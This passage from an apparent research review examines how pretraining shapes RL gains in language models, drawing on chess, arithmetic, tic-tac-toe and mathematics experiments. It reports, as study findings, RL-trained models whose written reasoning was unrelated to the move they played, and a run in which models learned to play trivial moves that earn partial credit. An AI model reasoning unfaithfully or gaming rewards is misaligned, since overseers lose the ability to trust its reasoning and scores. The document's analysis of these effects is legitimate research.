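Some of this rise follows from the form of the law. Because the loss cannot fall below $E$, $f$ has a maximum of about 68% at $10^{20}$ FLOPs of RL. The RL term, however, is linear and has no ceiling, and its slope increases with the amount of pretraining. Such a formula will always favour RL at a large enough budget. Real success rates level off, so a law that included the ceiling might give a different answer. The measured runs support the trend up to the largest budgets tested, and Shen and colleagues restrict their extrapolation to that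 range.

The exact share of the budget given to RL isn't very important either. In the example with a loss of 0.50, cutting RL from 26% of the budget to 15% would lower the score by only about a quarter of a point. Shen and colleagues find that a wide range of RL shares does almost as well as the best one, though the whole range moves up as the budget grows.

In theory, the best share of compute for RL need not always rise with the budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) derives the best split among pretraining, SFT and RL in a simplified mathematical model. As in the chess puzzles, RL rewards a sequence of decisions only if all of them are right. The best share for RL was larger when the SFT labels contained more errors, and it could rise over some ranges of budget and fall over others.

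### Where the straight line stops

Shen and colleagues describe the law as a local approximation. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such fits extrapolate on an ordinary language model, Qwen3-14B. They fitted a straight line and a sigmoid to the first 200 steps of RL, then continued training to step 350. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a run on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but a run on mathematics and programming began to level off, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that both the linear and sigmoid laws are good approximations only over a limited range, with a possible error that grows with the square of the range of success rates the fit covers.

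In chess, only the 20-million-parameter runs went far enough to show a performance ceiling. Across ten runs, the ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% and was higher for models with lower pretraining loss. This suggests that pretraining limits how far RL can go as well as how fast, but the ceiling wasn't measured for larger models, which would have needed about ten times as much RL compute per run. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models scored so close to the maximum that their slopes came out low, which weakened the relationship between slope and pretraining.

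A straight-line fit can fail even without a ceiling. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games and could predict the results of much larger runs from small ones. But in one game, the best achievable score did not follow a single line throughout training, and they argue that we should not expect scaling laws for every RL task.

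Shen and colleagues say that their exponents are not quantitative predictions for language models, because in chess the vocabulary is small, a program can check every answer, and the model needs no knowledge of the world. Each puzzle also has only one accepted solution, and no model in the study has more than a billion parameters. They did find a similar pattern of levels and slopes in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, but that does not make the percentages transferable. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by RL without SFT, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. We cannot tell from the chess frontier whether that was too little.

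### Pass@16 hardly moves

The joint law and the frontier both concern pass@1. Pass@16 barely changed during RL but kept rising with more pretraining. For the 680-million-parameter model, increasing pretraining from 0.32 billion to 48 billion tokens raised pass@16 after SFT from 35.5% to 81.4%. Someone who can check many attempts and keep the best should therefore spend more of the budget on pretraining than is optimal for pass@1.

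A lack of room for improvement cannot explain the flat curve for the small models. Before RL, even the 20-million-parameter model with the most pretraining failed to solve half of the puzzles in 16 tries each. Its pass@1 was 10.6%, so it would have solved 83% of the puzzles in 16 tries if all of them had been equally hard for it. Its successes were evidently concentrated on some puzzles, and it had almost no chance of solving others.

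A higher pass@1 with an unchanged pass@16 suggests sharpening but doesn't establish it. Sixteen tries are few compared with the 1,024 that Yue and colleagues allowed on competition problems. If RL raised the success rate on a puzzle from 0.01% to 0.5%, a fiftyfold improvement, pass@16 on that puzzle would still be only about 8%. An average can also stay flat because gains on some puzzles cancel losses on others. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the probabilities of individual moves.

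## Chess: what RL changes in the choice of moves

Pass@k measures only whether a model solved a puzzle. Shen and colleagues also measured how likely the model was to play each legal move before and after RL. They did this for one model, which had 50 million parameters and was pretrained on 4.6 billion tokens, over its first 750 steps of RL.

### From traces to move probabilities

The model writes a trace before it moves, and different traces lead to different moves, so no single output gives a move's probability. Shen and colleagues sampled 128 traces for each position. After each trace $r_k$, they multiplied the probabilities of the four tokens that spell a move, did the same for every other legal move, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. A move's overall probability is its average over the traces:

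$$\hat\pi(a)=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{k=1}^{128}\pi(a\mid r_k).$$

If a knight move has a probability of 80% after a quarter of the traces and almost zero after the rest, its overall probability is about 20%.

This method is more sensitive than sampling 128 moves and counting them, because it can detect a move that has a 0.1% chance after every trace. It is less reliable for a move that becomes likely only after an unusual trace. If one trace in 500 leads to the move, a sample of 128 traces will contain no such trace 77% of the time.

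### A test of pure sharpening

If RL only made the model more confident in what it already preferred, the new probabilities could be the old ones raised to some power $\alpha$ above 1 and rescaled:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a)\propto\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=2$, for example, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% go to 78%, 20% and 2%. The order of the moves never changes. Taking logarithms, for any two moves $a$ and $b$,

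$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{RL}}(b)}=\alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(b)}.$$

A plot of the log-probabilities after RL against those before it, with each position's average subtracted from both, should therefore be a straight line with slope $\alpha$.

After 750 steps, the best slope was 1.13, so RL sharpened the model's choices on average. But the line fitted only moderately well, with an $R^2$ of 0.56, and the slopes for individual positions varied widely. Shen and colleagues also looked for the single power that brought the old probabilities closest to the new ones. It was 1.35, and it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two models. The 17% is more informative than the $R^2$, which would be 1 if RL had changed nothing, because RL starts from the SFT model.

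This is good evidence against uniform sharpening of the moves, but weaker evidence against sharpening in the sense of the pass@k debate. Suppose the correct move starts in third place at 20% and RL raises it to 80%. Raising all the probabilities to the same power can't produce this change, because it would keep the moves in the same order. Yet the model could easily find the correct move before RL if it was sampled several times. RL rewards correct moves whatever their rank, so there was little reason to expect uniform sharpening.

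The traces complicate the test further, because sharpening the distribution over complete answers (trace plus move) can alone reverse the order of the moves. If 60 different traces with a probability of 1% each lead to a wrong move, and four traces with a probability of 10% each lead to the right one, the wrong move is ahead, 60% to 40%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers and rescaling them to sum to 1 puts the right move ahead with 87%, because its probability was concentrated in a few traces.

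### Three kinds of change

Shen and colleagues then sorted positions by what happened to the correct move, distinguishing moves among the model's three most likely from those ranked lower. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the three main categories. In the last two rows, at least three wrong moves start above 3%.

| Kind of change | Correct move | Most likely wrong move |
|---|---|---|
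| Correct move reinforced | 35% → 75% | 30% → 15% |
| Correct move raised from low probability | 3% → 40% | 45% → 30% |
| Wrong move reinforced | 3% → 1% | 45% → 80% |

In *ground-truth amplification*, the correct move is among the top three both before and after RL, and its probability rises. In *tail discovery*, the correct move starts outside the top three with a probability below 5% and enters the top three after RL. In *wrong-mode amplification*, the correct move stays outside the top three, while the SFT model's most probable wrong move remains there and becomes more likely. Smaller categories cover correct moves that enter the top three from an initial probability of 5% or more, correct moves that drop out of the top three, and everything else.

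On the easiest puzzles, rated 800 to 1200, RL reinforced a correct move in most positions. As the puzzles got harder, up to those rated above 2400, tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification each accounted for a larger share of positions.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. On easy puzzles, the SFT model usually has the correct move in its top three already, which rules out the other two categories. Hard puzzles have more positions where those categories can apply. To test whether RL works differently on hard puzzles, one could take only the positions where the correct move started below 5% and compare how often RL promoted it at each level of difficulty.

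One of the hardest puzzles is an example of a discovery. The correct move takes a piece from b6 to e3, but the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many candidates, though the correct move remained unlikely. During RL it became the most likely move, while another wrong move, from b6 to b4, kept a substantial share of the probability.

RL reinforces wrong moves even though they never earn a reward. If all eight attempts at a hard puzzle fail, GRPO gets no training signal from it. A likely source is the easier puzzles, which made up 70% of the RL data. A habit that works there, such as giving check whenever possible, would grow stronger everywhere, including in positions where it loses. A reward that grades every move might correct such habits sooner. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, rewards from a network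 that rates chess moves often worked better than right-or-wrong rewards.

Shen and colleagues use this mixture of changes to explain why RL raised pass@1 but barely changed pass@16. Discoveries make some puzzles solvable within 16 tries, while reinforced mistakes mean others are no longer solvable in that many. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require calculating how much each category raised or lowered pass@16.

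### How rare is "nearly absent"?

The study's strongest claim here is that on hard puzzles, RL brings out correct moves that were "nearly absent" before. If so, RL does more than make the model favor moves it already preferred, but this conclusion depends on the 5% threshold.

A chess position often has about thirty legal moves. The SFT puzzles seem to have had closer to 24, since the researchers say that eight first moves are about a third of those available. A player choosing at random among 24 moves would pick each one 4.2% of the time, so a correct move can be classed as nearly absent even when the model plays it about as often as chance would. A model that plays the correct move 4% of the time would find it at least once in 16 tries about half the time, and in 128 tries almost always. A move played 0.01% of the time is also classed as nearly absent, but it would rarely appear even in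 128 tries.

By the standard Yue and colleagues used, raising a move's probability from 4% to 60% is sharpening, because repeated sampling from the SFT model would have found the move anyway, while raising it from 0.01% would be expansion. The category includes both cases, and the published shares do not separate them. According to pavelslab-nyu, the model already solved 60.9% of the puzzles on one of the study's benchmarks within 16 tries before RL, so many of its correct moves were already likely enough to appear in a small number of samples.

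The definition also fails to require that the correct move gain probability. Suppose the correct move ranks fourth at 3% before RL, and RL then puts 92% on one move and 4% on another. The correct move could fall to 2%, rank third and still count as discovered. Such cases may be rare, but requiring a minimum gain in probability would exclude them.

However, RL could bring new puzzles within reach just by raising the probability of moves the model already sometimes plays. Most puzzles need several correct moves in a row, so, as with the steps of the arithmetic problems, a model may be able to find each move but almost never find all of them in one attempt. If a puzzle takes three moves and RL raises the probability of each from 4% to 50%, pass@128 rises from under 1% to almost 100%. The study reports pass@k only up to 16, so whether this happened often in chess is unknown.

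The data show that RL reordered the model's preferences on puzzles outside its training set. The model could not have learned those moves by finding them by chance in the test positions, so something it learned elsewhere carried over. This is generalisation, but it is unclear whether the model acquired a new skill or applied an old one more consistently. A recount with a threshold of 0.1% would help, and anyone could do it because Pre2Post-Chess-RL includes public checkpoints from this run for every 100 steps up to step 2,000.

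### Broader search, but hardly any deeper

Each trace is a list of moves, so Shen and colleagues could rebuild it as a tree of possible games and measure how the tree changed during RL. They compared two runs that had used the same pretraining compute, one with a 20-million-parameter model and one with a 50-million-parameter model.

After RL, the models considered more alternatives at each point, while their longest line stayed about the same length or became slightly shorter. Stockfish also ranked the candidate moves higher, both for the models' own moves and, to a lesser extent, for the replies they predicted from the opponent. The correct move appeared in the trace more often, and the models more often played the best move they had considered. They also went back to earlier lines more, departing from the branch-by-branch order of their SFT examples.

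Shen and colleagues say that the models still struggle to recover continuations of more than five moves, but the measurement they cite only goes up to four moves, counting both sides. Even at that length, few of the larger model's traces contained all of the player's correct moves after 1,000 steps of RL.

The SFT data may be partly responsible for the lack of depth. The example traces covered eight first moves but followed each line for only about five moves, which taught the models a broad, shallow style of search before RL began. RL improved the search within that style. Training on traces with fewer and longer lines would show whether the lack of depth comes from RL or from the examples.

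Another experiment indicates that the traces influence the moves. While the SFT model was writing its trace, the researchers replaced its predicted opponent replies with the real ones from the puzzle and let it continue, which raised its pass@1. The replacements supply part of the solution, so the result doesn't measure the model's own strength, but the model could benefit from them only by using the trace.

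### Strong moves with unrelated reasoning

That link between trace and move can break when a model reasons in English. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model, to play from a text diagram of the board. One SFT mixture included examples that gave only the best move. The other included examples that gave a best line (the next four to six moves with good play on both sides), followed by the resulting change in a chess engine's evaluation. Both mixtures also included other chess data. They then used RL to reward the model on four tasks, such as finding the best move and listing a piece's legal moves.

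Each cell gives the result after SFT and then after RL. The rank runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the reasoning from 1 to 10.

| Main SFT data | Answers that were legal moves | Average rank of those moves | Legal moves among those mentioned in the reasoning | Judged quality of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 55% → 98% | 0.62 → 0.82 | 48% → 83% | 5.0 → 2.2 |
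| Best lines | 52% → 93% | 0.60 → 0.75 | 48% → 88% | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Best moves, then best lines | 54% → 98% | 0.58 → 0.83 | 47% → 90% | 5.1 → 4.8 |

The model trained on best moves played well, but its reasoning often had little to do with its answer. In one example, it discussed moving the king to f2 and activating the rooks, then played b2b3, which it had not mentioned. Training on best lines kept the reasoning consistent with the move and made RL more stable. All three models had the same base model and RL tasks, so the difference comes from the SFT data.

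Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that training on best lines teaches the model how positions develop, whereas training on best moves builds a strong intuition that it cannot explain. A simpler explanation may be that the best-move examples instructed the model to answer immediately, so it learned to choose moves without reasoning, and RL put no pressure on it to connect its moves to its reasoning. Either way, rewarding only the final move does not guarantee that the written reasoning produced it.

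The evidence for best lines is less consistent at smaller scale. After SFT on a quarter as many tokens, with best lines as the main chess data and little of the other material, the judged quality fell from 4.2 to 2.4 during RL, almost as far as with best moves. The score averages faithfulness with two other qualities, and the judge agreed only moderately with the researchers' own ratings. A high faithfulness score means only that the text fits the move, and showing that the text led to the move would require an intervention like the one on the chess traces.

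In the same small run, RL also raised the share of trivial moves, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board, from 2% to 64%. These moves are usually legal and seldom disastrous, so a model can earn partial credit for them without understanding the position well. Larger SFT runs made trivial moves less common but did not eliminate them.

Three measurements taken after SFT predicted how well a model would perform after RL: its average score on the tasks, the share of legal moves among those it mentioned, and the judged quality of its reasoning. The third is surprising because the best-move model ended up playing well but reasoning poorly. Sound reasoning before RL may indicate that a model is capable, but RL may not use that reasoning.

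### Internal features in tic-tac-toe

A model's written reasoning can mislead, so Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked inside the network. They used GRPO to teach tic-tac-toe to three small language models. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can label every one with its best moves. Their strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose a best move 8.0% of the time before RL and 75.6% of the time after being trained with RL first on legal moves and then on best moves.

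Some of that gain came from learning to give legal moves. Before RL, only 11.7% of the model's answers were legal when it was asked for just a move, perhaps partly because the task used an unfamiliar code that numbered the squares 1 to 9 for X and 10 to 18 for O. But the model learned more than the code, since after RL it found a best move 63.6% of the time in positions with at least five legal moves, compared with 39.2% for random legal play. It did about as well on positions it had not trained on, which is evidence against simple memorisation.

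Nagar and Tan trained probes on the network's hidden states at the end of the prompt. They scored the probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Property of the position | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strategic situation, such as a forced block or a certain win | 0.686 | 0.684 |

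In the middle layers, RL made the stage of the game the main feature separating one position from another and reduced the importance of whose turn it was. The strategic situation remained a weak feature throughout. Nagar and Tan conclude that RL taught the model to rely more on facts already visible in the prompt and did not give it higher-level concepts.

They then tested which hidden states affect the answer, using 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. While the model processed one board, they replaced its hidden state at the answer with the state from the other board. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other board's best move in 66 pairs, up from 10 without the replacement. The same replacement at three middle layers had no effect. The model therefore did not settle on its move in the middle of the network, where RL had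 produced the reorganisation.

The probes do not fully support the conclusion about missing concepts. They read the network before it had written any reasoning, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge, so they would miss a threat that the model worked out in its trace. In some traces the model does look ahead. In one, it reasons that a certain move will force the opponent to block, though it also misdescribes the board. In chess, the measurable improvements in search appeared in the moves the model wrote down, which these probes do not cover.

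## Repeating the experiment on ordinary text

The arithmetic and chess models were not trained on web pages. To test whether their results carry over to language models, a few groups have pretrained models from scratch on real documents while tracking what went into the corpus. These experiments lose some precision, because a program can't parse every step of free-form text and researchers can't identify every skill a corpus teaches from a list of its sources. But they can still change the pretraining and run RL again.

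### RL on a barely pretrained model

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues at Harvard pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. About 60% of the tokens were high-quality web data and 20% were mathematics.

They saved checkpoints throughout pretraining and trained each one further in three ways: with RL, with SFT on worked solutions, and with SFT followed by RL on the same questions. The questions came from OpenMathInstruct. Some runs used only those modelled on GSM8K, and others used the full collection, most of which resembles the harder MATH benchmark. They used GRPO for RL, with a reward for the correct final answer and a small one for the correct format. Every run continued until it stopped improving.

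RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% for a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, a fifth of what the Chinchilla formula recommends for a model of this size. The formatting reward is unlikely to explain much of this gain, because the checkpoints were tested before RL with eight worked examples in the prompt to show them the format, and after RL with none. With 10 billion or more tokens of pretraining, direct RL beat SFT on pass@1 and did about as well as SFT followed by RL.

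The 18% is a best case, however. At checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the paper reports only runs with non-trivial performance. In a companion post to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal explains that the team ran four seeds at these early checkpoints and reported the best. If each run had only a 30% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed 76% of the time. The result therefore shows that RL can work this early, but not that it usually does.

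The failures were also hard to detect during training. At 4 billion tokens, a good seed and a bad one had nearly identical rewards on the training questions, but on held-out questions the bad seed earned only the reward for format. Its pass@1 on GSM8K barely rose and its pass@32 fell. The model had apparently learned something that worked only on the training questions. By 10 billion tokens the problem had disappeared.

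Early RL can also take a lot of compute. The GSM8K-style set has about 80,000 questions, and the listed settings are 32 answers per question and ten passes through the data. If an answer averaged 200 tokens, RL would take as much compute as pretraining on about 8.5 billion tokens, according to Zhang and colleagues' conversion formula. That is twice what the earliest checkpoint had received. Shen and colleagues found in chess that starting RL from a weakly pretrained model was a poor use of a fixed compute budget. A checkpoint can gain a lot from RL and still gain more from further pretraining, so the two findings are compatible.

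Bansal and colleagues tested whether sampling more answers per question helps at an early checkpoint, where correct answers are rare. They sorted questions by how often a model solved them, then ran GRPO with groups of 5 or 64 answers. Both group sizes reached similar final scores, and the small groups often needed less compute to get there. The odds of sampling a right answer may explain why. At a 5% success rate, a group of 5 contains a right answer 23% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 96% of the time. Each large group carries more information, but 320 answers make only 5 of them, all of which probably contain a right answer. The same 320 answers make 64 small groups, of which about 14 contain one.

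### Does SFT cause the sharpening?

RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. In the standard order, SFT raised pass@32 considerably, then RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that this sharpening comes from the preceding SFT rather than RL itself. They suggest that SFT has already trained the model on solutions to the questions used for RL, so RL refines those solutions and discovers little.

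From 10 billion tokens onwards, however, direct RL raised pass@32 to about the level reached by SFT alone or SFT followed by RL. This is impressive for a method that uses no worked solutions, but it doesn't show that SFT prevents a model from finding solutions that direct RL would have found. The paper also illustrates the contrast with only one pair of training curves and reports pass@k only up to k = 32.

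The comparison also depends on how much SFT data the model gets. The main runs used one solution per question, which the researchers consider realistic. OpenMathInstruct has about 23 per question, and when they used all of them, SFT alone beat direct RL on pass@8 and pass@32. Training on varied worked solutions can apparently expand the range of problems a model solves more than its own exploration does.

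SFT lowered scores on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct RL left them essentially unchanged. Bansal and colleagues also tried averaging an SFT update and an RL update at every step. This gave the best pass@32 of any method with one solution per question and preserved abilities outside mathematics, but pass@1 was lower than with SFT or direct RL.

### More mathematics or a larger model

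Direct RL did less well on MATH, where it improved every checkpoint but never caught up with SFT. The researchers therefore pretrained two more models, one with an extra 10 billion tokens of math-rich text and one with four times as many parameters. The compute figures below use the usual estimate of six floating-point operations per parameter per token.

| Pretraining | Approximate compute | Direct RL on MATH |
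|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | modest gain, behind SFT |
| 1 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | much larger gain, level with SFT |
| 4 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 12 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | higher score, but no larger gain |

Adding the extra data took 20% more compute and using the larger model took 300% more, so adding data was a far more compute-efficient way to make RL more effective. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues, whose arithmetic models gained most from RL on problems just within their reach. The extra mathematics probably brought more of the MATH questions within reach. *Echo Chamber* had found that the pretraining mixture determines which answer format RL amplifies, and here the mixture also affected how much RL could improve performance.

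This comparison is about how much each model gained from RL. The larger model scored higher than the original small one both before and after RL, so someone who wants the best final score may still prefer it. It was also pretrained on only 12.5 tokens per parameter, below the Chinchilla recommendation of about 20, and might have gained more from RL after longer pretraining.

The added data also resembled the test problems, since over a billion of the extra tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, written as conversations or programs. The experiment therefore supports adding data similar to the RL problems, which is a narrower claim than saying that data matter more than model size.

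### A hundred models with every stage varied

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) had already varied more of the pipeline. They trained over 100 models, mainly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, on up to 320 billion tokens of educational web pages. Most models then went through mid-training on mathematical web text, followed by SFT and RL with PPO. The RL questions did not overlap with the SFT questions.

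Their results also suggest that relevant data matters. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 160 billion tokens scored 6% on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K after SFT alone. Adding mid-training on 42 billion tokens of mathematics and 8 billion of ordinary web text before SFT raised the score to 21%. RL gave larger gains as the amount of mathematics grew. Without any mid-training, RL sometimes left the model worse than it had been after SFT.

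The next table gives average scores on GSM8K and MATH after SFT and then after RL. All five models had the same mid-training.

| Parameters | Web tokens | Single most likely answer | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1 → 18.0 | 35.1 → 45.4 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8 → 17.5 | 34.5 → 45.1 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1 → 20.1 | 36.0 → 49.0 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3 → 15.7 | 34.2 → 43.0 |
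| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0 → 27.8 | 47.6 → 58.4 |

At 160 billion tokens, the larger model scored far higher, but RL raised pass@16 by almost the same amount in both models (10.8 and 10.6 points). Bansal and colleagues reported the same pattern in models with much less pretraining. At 80 billion tokens, the larger model had no advantage, so size helped only when there was enough training text.

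In chess, RL improved models faster if they had seen more pretraining tokens. But in the table, RL raised the single-answer score by about 6 points whether the model had seen 80 or 320 billion tokens of web text. General web pages may do little for mathematical RL once a model has seen 42 billion tokens of mathematics, whereas every chess game is relevant to chess puzzles.

The second is the claim that RL sharpens when it follows SFT. In all five models, RL still raised pass@16 by 9 to 13 points after SFT. Qi and colleagues used different questions for the two stages and only a brief round of SFT, while Bansal and colleagues reused the same questions and ran SFT until it stopped helping. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Longer SFT reduced the gains from RL in *EvoLM*, but nobody has varied only the overlap between the questions. With longer RL, pass@16 began to fall after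 four passes through the RL data, even as the share of right answers kept rising.

### The trouble with intermediate checkpoints

Saving checkpoints from one long run takes much less compute than pretraining a separate model for each amount of data, but it introduces a bias. Towards the end of training, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the model improves as its parameters settle. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is saved before this improvement.

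Qi and colleagues compared a checkpoint taken 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with a model whose whole training schedule lasted 40 billion tokens. After the same SFT, the checkpoint solved 9.4% of the easiest MATH problems within 16 tries, and the model that had completed its schedule solved 18.0%. The researchers did not apply RL to either model.

Bansal and colleagues took their checkpoints from a run in which the learning rate fell gradually over all 50 billion tokens. Their earliest checkpoints may therefore understate what a model trained on just 4 billion tokens could do. The trend along the run is also harder to interpret, because later checkpoints had trained on more text and at a lower learning rate.

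### The chess law on mathematical text

Shen and colleagues avoided most of this problem when they tested their chess results on text. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens and took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They trained a copy of each checkpoint on 5 billion more tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. They then gave each copy one pass of SFT on about 860,000 worked mathematics problems, followed by up to 3,000 steps of GRPO on 24,900 problems from GSM8K, MATH and a harder collection. They measured pass@1 on 500 held-out problems and on the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks.

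Both parts of the chess law roughly held for text. Checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and this relationship became tighter with more RL compute. Checkpoints pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL, with a slope that grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens.

Shen and colleagues call this a qualitative case study and early evidence, which is a fair description. The 14 checkpoints come from one pretraining run, so they are much less informative than 14 separately pretrained models. Each checkpoint includes all the training of the earlier ones, and a peculiarity of the corpus or settings would affect them all. Almost anything that improves steadily during pretraining would correlate with the score after RL.

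Using a single model size also makes it hard to separately test the law's two claims, that loss predicts the level and that tokens predict the slope. Within one run, loss falls as tokens accumulate, so ranking the checkpoints by loss gives nearly the same order as ranking them by tokens. The chess study could separate the two predictors because models of different sizes reached similar losses after different amounts of data. The text results could equally mean that later checkpoints do better on both level and slope.

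Several of the chess results had no counterpart in the mathematics run. Shen and colleagues used only one model size, so they could not estimate how model size affects the slope or work out how to divide compute between pretraining and RL. They reported only pass@1, so whether the pass@16 curves are also flat on text remains untested. The analysis of individual moves has no direct equivalent either, because free-form mathematics has no short list of legal next steps.

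According to the main description, 70% of the pretraining text was mathematical web text, compared with 20% mathematics in Bansal and colleagues' corpus, but a table in the appendix lists only the mixture that made up the other 30%. If most of the tokens were mathematical, more pretraining meant more training on relevant material, as in chess. That could explain why the slope kept rising here while extra web pages made little difference in *EvoLM*.

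### How much worked reasoning to mix in

If relevant data makes RL more effective, developers need to decide how much of it to include. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a rule for choosing this amount in a small artificial world, then checked it in increasingly realistic settings.

The world consists of entities and relations. A single fact might be that Ann's assessor is Bob. A chain follows several relations in turn, such as Ann's assessor's trainer. The training data includes every fact on its own, but a fraction $q$ of the facts never appears in a worked chain. The question is how to weight single facts against chains of length $L$ so that the model learns to use those held-out facts in a chain.

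Let $\beta$ be the weight on single facts and $1-\beta$ the weight on chains. For a simplified transformer, Huang and colleagues show that early progress on the held-out facts is approximately proportional to

$$\beta(1-\beta)\left[\beta+\frac{1-\beta}{z}\right],\qquad z=L(1-q).$$

Each factor has a plain meaning. The first is $\beta$ because only single-fact examples teach the held-out facts. The second is $1-\beta$ because only chains teach the model to look up a fact at a later step. The bracket measures how well the model knows the facts that do occur in chains, which it learns from both kinds of example and needs in order to learn chaining. Maximising the product gives

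$$\beta^*=\frac{1}{2-z+\sqrt{z^2-z+1}}.$$

The best weight on single facts always lies between one third and two thirds. Some values are:

| Chain length | 30% of facts held out | 70% of facts held out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 44% |
| 4 | 60% | 52% |

Huang and colleagues find it surprising that longer chains call for more weight on single facts. They explain that long traces use up more of a fixed budget. In the derivation itself, the effect comes from averaging the loss over a chain's steps, which gives each fact less weight in a longer chain.

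The theorem applies to a world with many entities, in which exactly one relation leads from any entity to any other. It also describes only the very start of learning. With $N$ entities and a fixed training time, the improvement being maximised shrinks as $1/N^4$, so the model has barely begun to use the held-out facts. The same mixture might not be best later in training.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with standard attention on 64 entities and 8 relations, and the direction of the rule mostly held. A mixture beat either kind of data alone. The best share of single facts generally rose with chain length and fell as they held out more facts. Chains of three and four steps with 30% of facts held out were exceptions, but several mixtures scored almost equally well in those cases.

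Next they wrote the facts as English sentences about 32 people and trained a six-layer model with 12 million parameters. Mixtures again beat both extremes in every setting. The best mixtures for chains of four relations contained more single facts than those for chains of two or three. Holding out more facts lowered the best accuracy and generally narrowed the range of good mixtures or moved it towards fewer single facts.

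In the last step, Huang and colleagues pretrained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of real mathematical text, mixing general mathematical web pages with worked problems from a collection called MathLake. MathLake has only 277 million tokens, so increasing its share of the mix meant repeating it many times. The researchers measured the average loss per token on GSM8K solutions.

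| Share of MathLake | Passes through MathLake | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.785 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.613 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 1.608 |
| 30% | 10.8 | 1.674 |
| 50% | 18 | 1.768 |
| 100% | 36 | 7.513 |

A mixture again worked best, but it contained 80% general text, well outside the formula's range of one third to two thirds. The formula's numbers therefore do not carry over. This is unsurprising, because mathematical web pages contain reasoning as well as facts, and the theory leaves out the harm from repeating MathLake when its share is large. The best share of worked reasoning might have been much higher if 20 times as much of it had been available.

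Huang and colleagues report that the predicted trends carried over, both when they made less of MathLake available and when they used only its easier or harder half. The evidence is thin because they compared only three mixtures, with 10%, 20% and 30% MathLake, and estimated uncertainty by resampling the test questions, which does not capture variation between training runs. In the main sweep, the losses at 10% and 20% differ by only 0.005.

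They also tested when to introduce the worked problems. With the total amount fixed, introducing them from the start gave a loss of 1.744, waiting until 40% of the way through training gave 1.771, and waiting until 80% gave 2.411. A later start packs the same material into fewer steps, so the 80% run trained only on MathLake at the end, and its loss reflects that as well as the delay. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) examined the same choice at a much larger scale, with an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on 1 trillion tokens. According to Huang and colleagues, it found that early reasoning data gave a benefit that SFT on the same material could not fully replace.

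A lower loss on GSM8K solutions doesn't guarantee more correct answers, and some of the improvement may come from matching the style of the solutions. Huang and colleagues also stopped after pretraining, so they don't know which mixture would be the best starting point for RL. Zhao and colleagues ran RL on models of the same size for *Echo Chamber*, so it should be feasible to run RL on models pretrained on each mixture.

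## Why the studies disagree on whether RL adds new abilities

The studies differ in so many ways that their conclusions are hard to compare directly. The table below includes one more controlled case. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a transformer to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to a target symbol. This appears to be the same experiment as in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence.

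| Study | What the researchers controlled | Parameters | SFT before RL | Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | RL, in their own runs | 7–32 billion | mostly no | pass@k up to 1,024 | sharpening |
| *Echo Chamber* | pretraining mixture and RL | 150 million, 1 billion | no, but solved problems in pretraining | pass@64 | sharpening on GSM8K, possible expansion on AIME |
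| Yuan and colleagues | SFT and RL problems | 8 billion | yes | pass@k up to 1,024 | expansion on long chains, sharpening on short ones |
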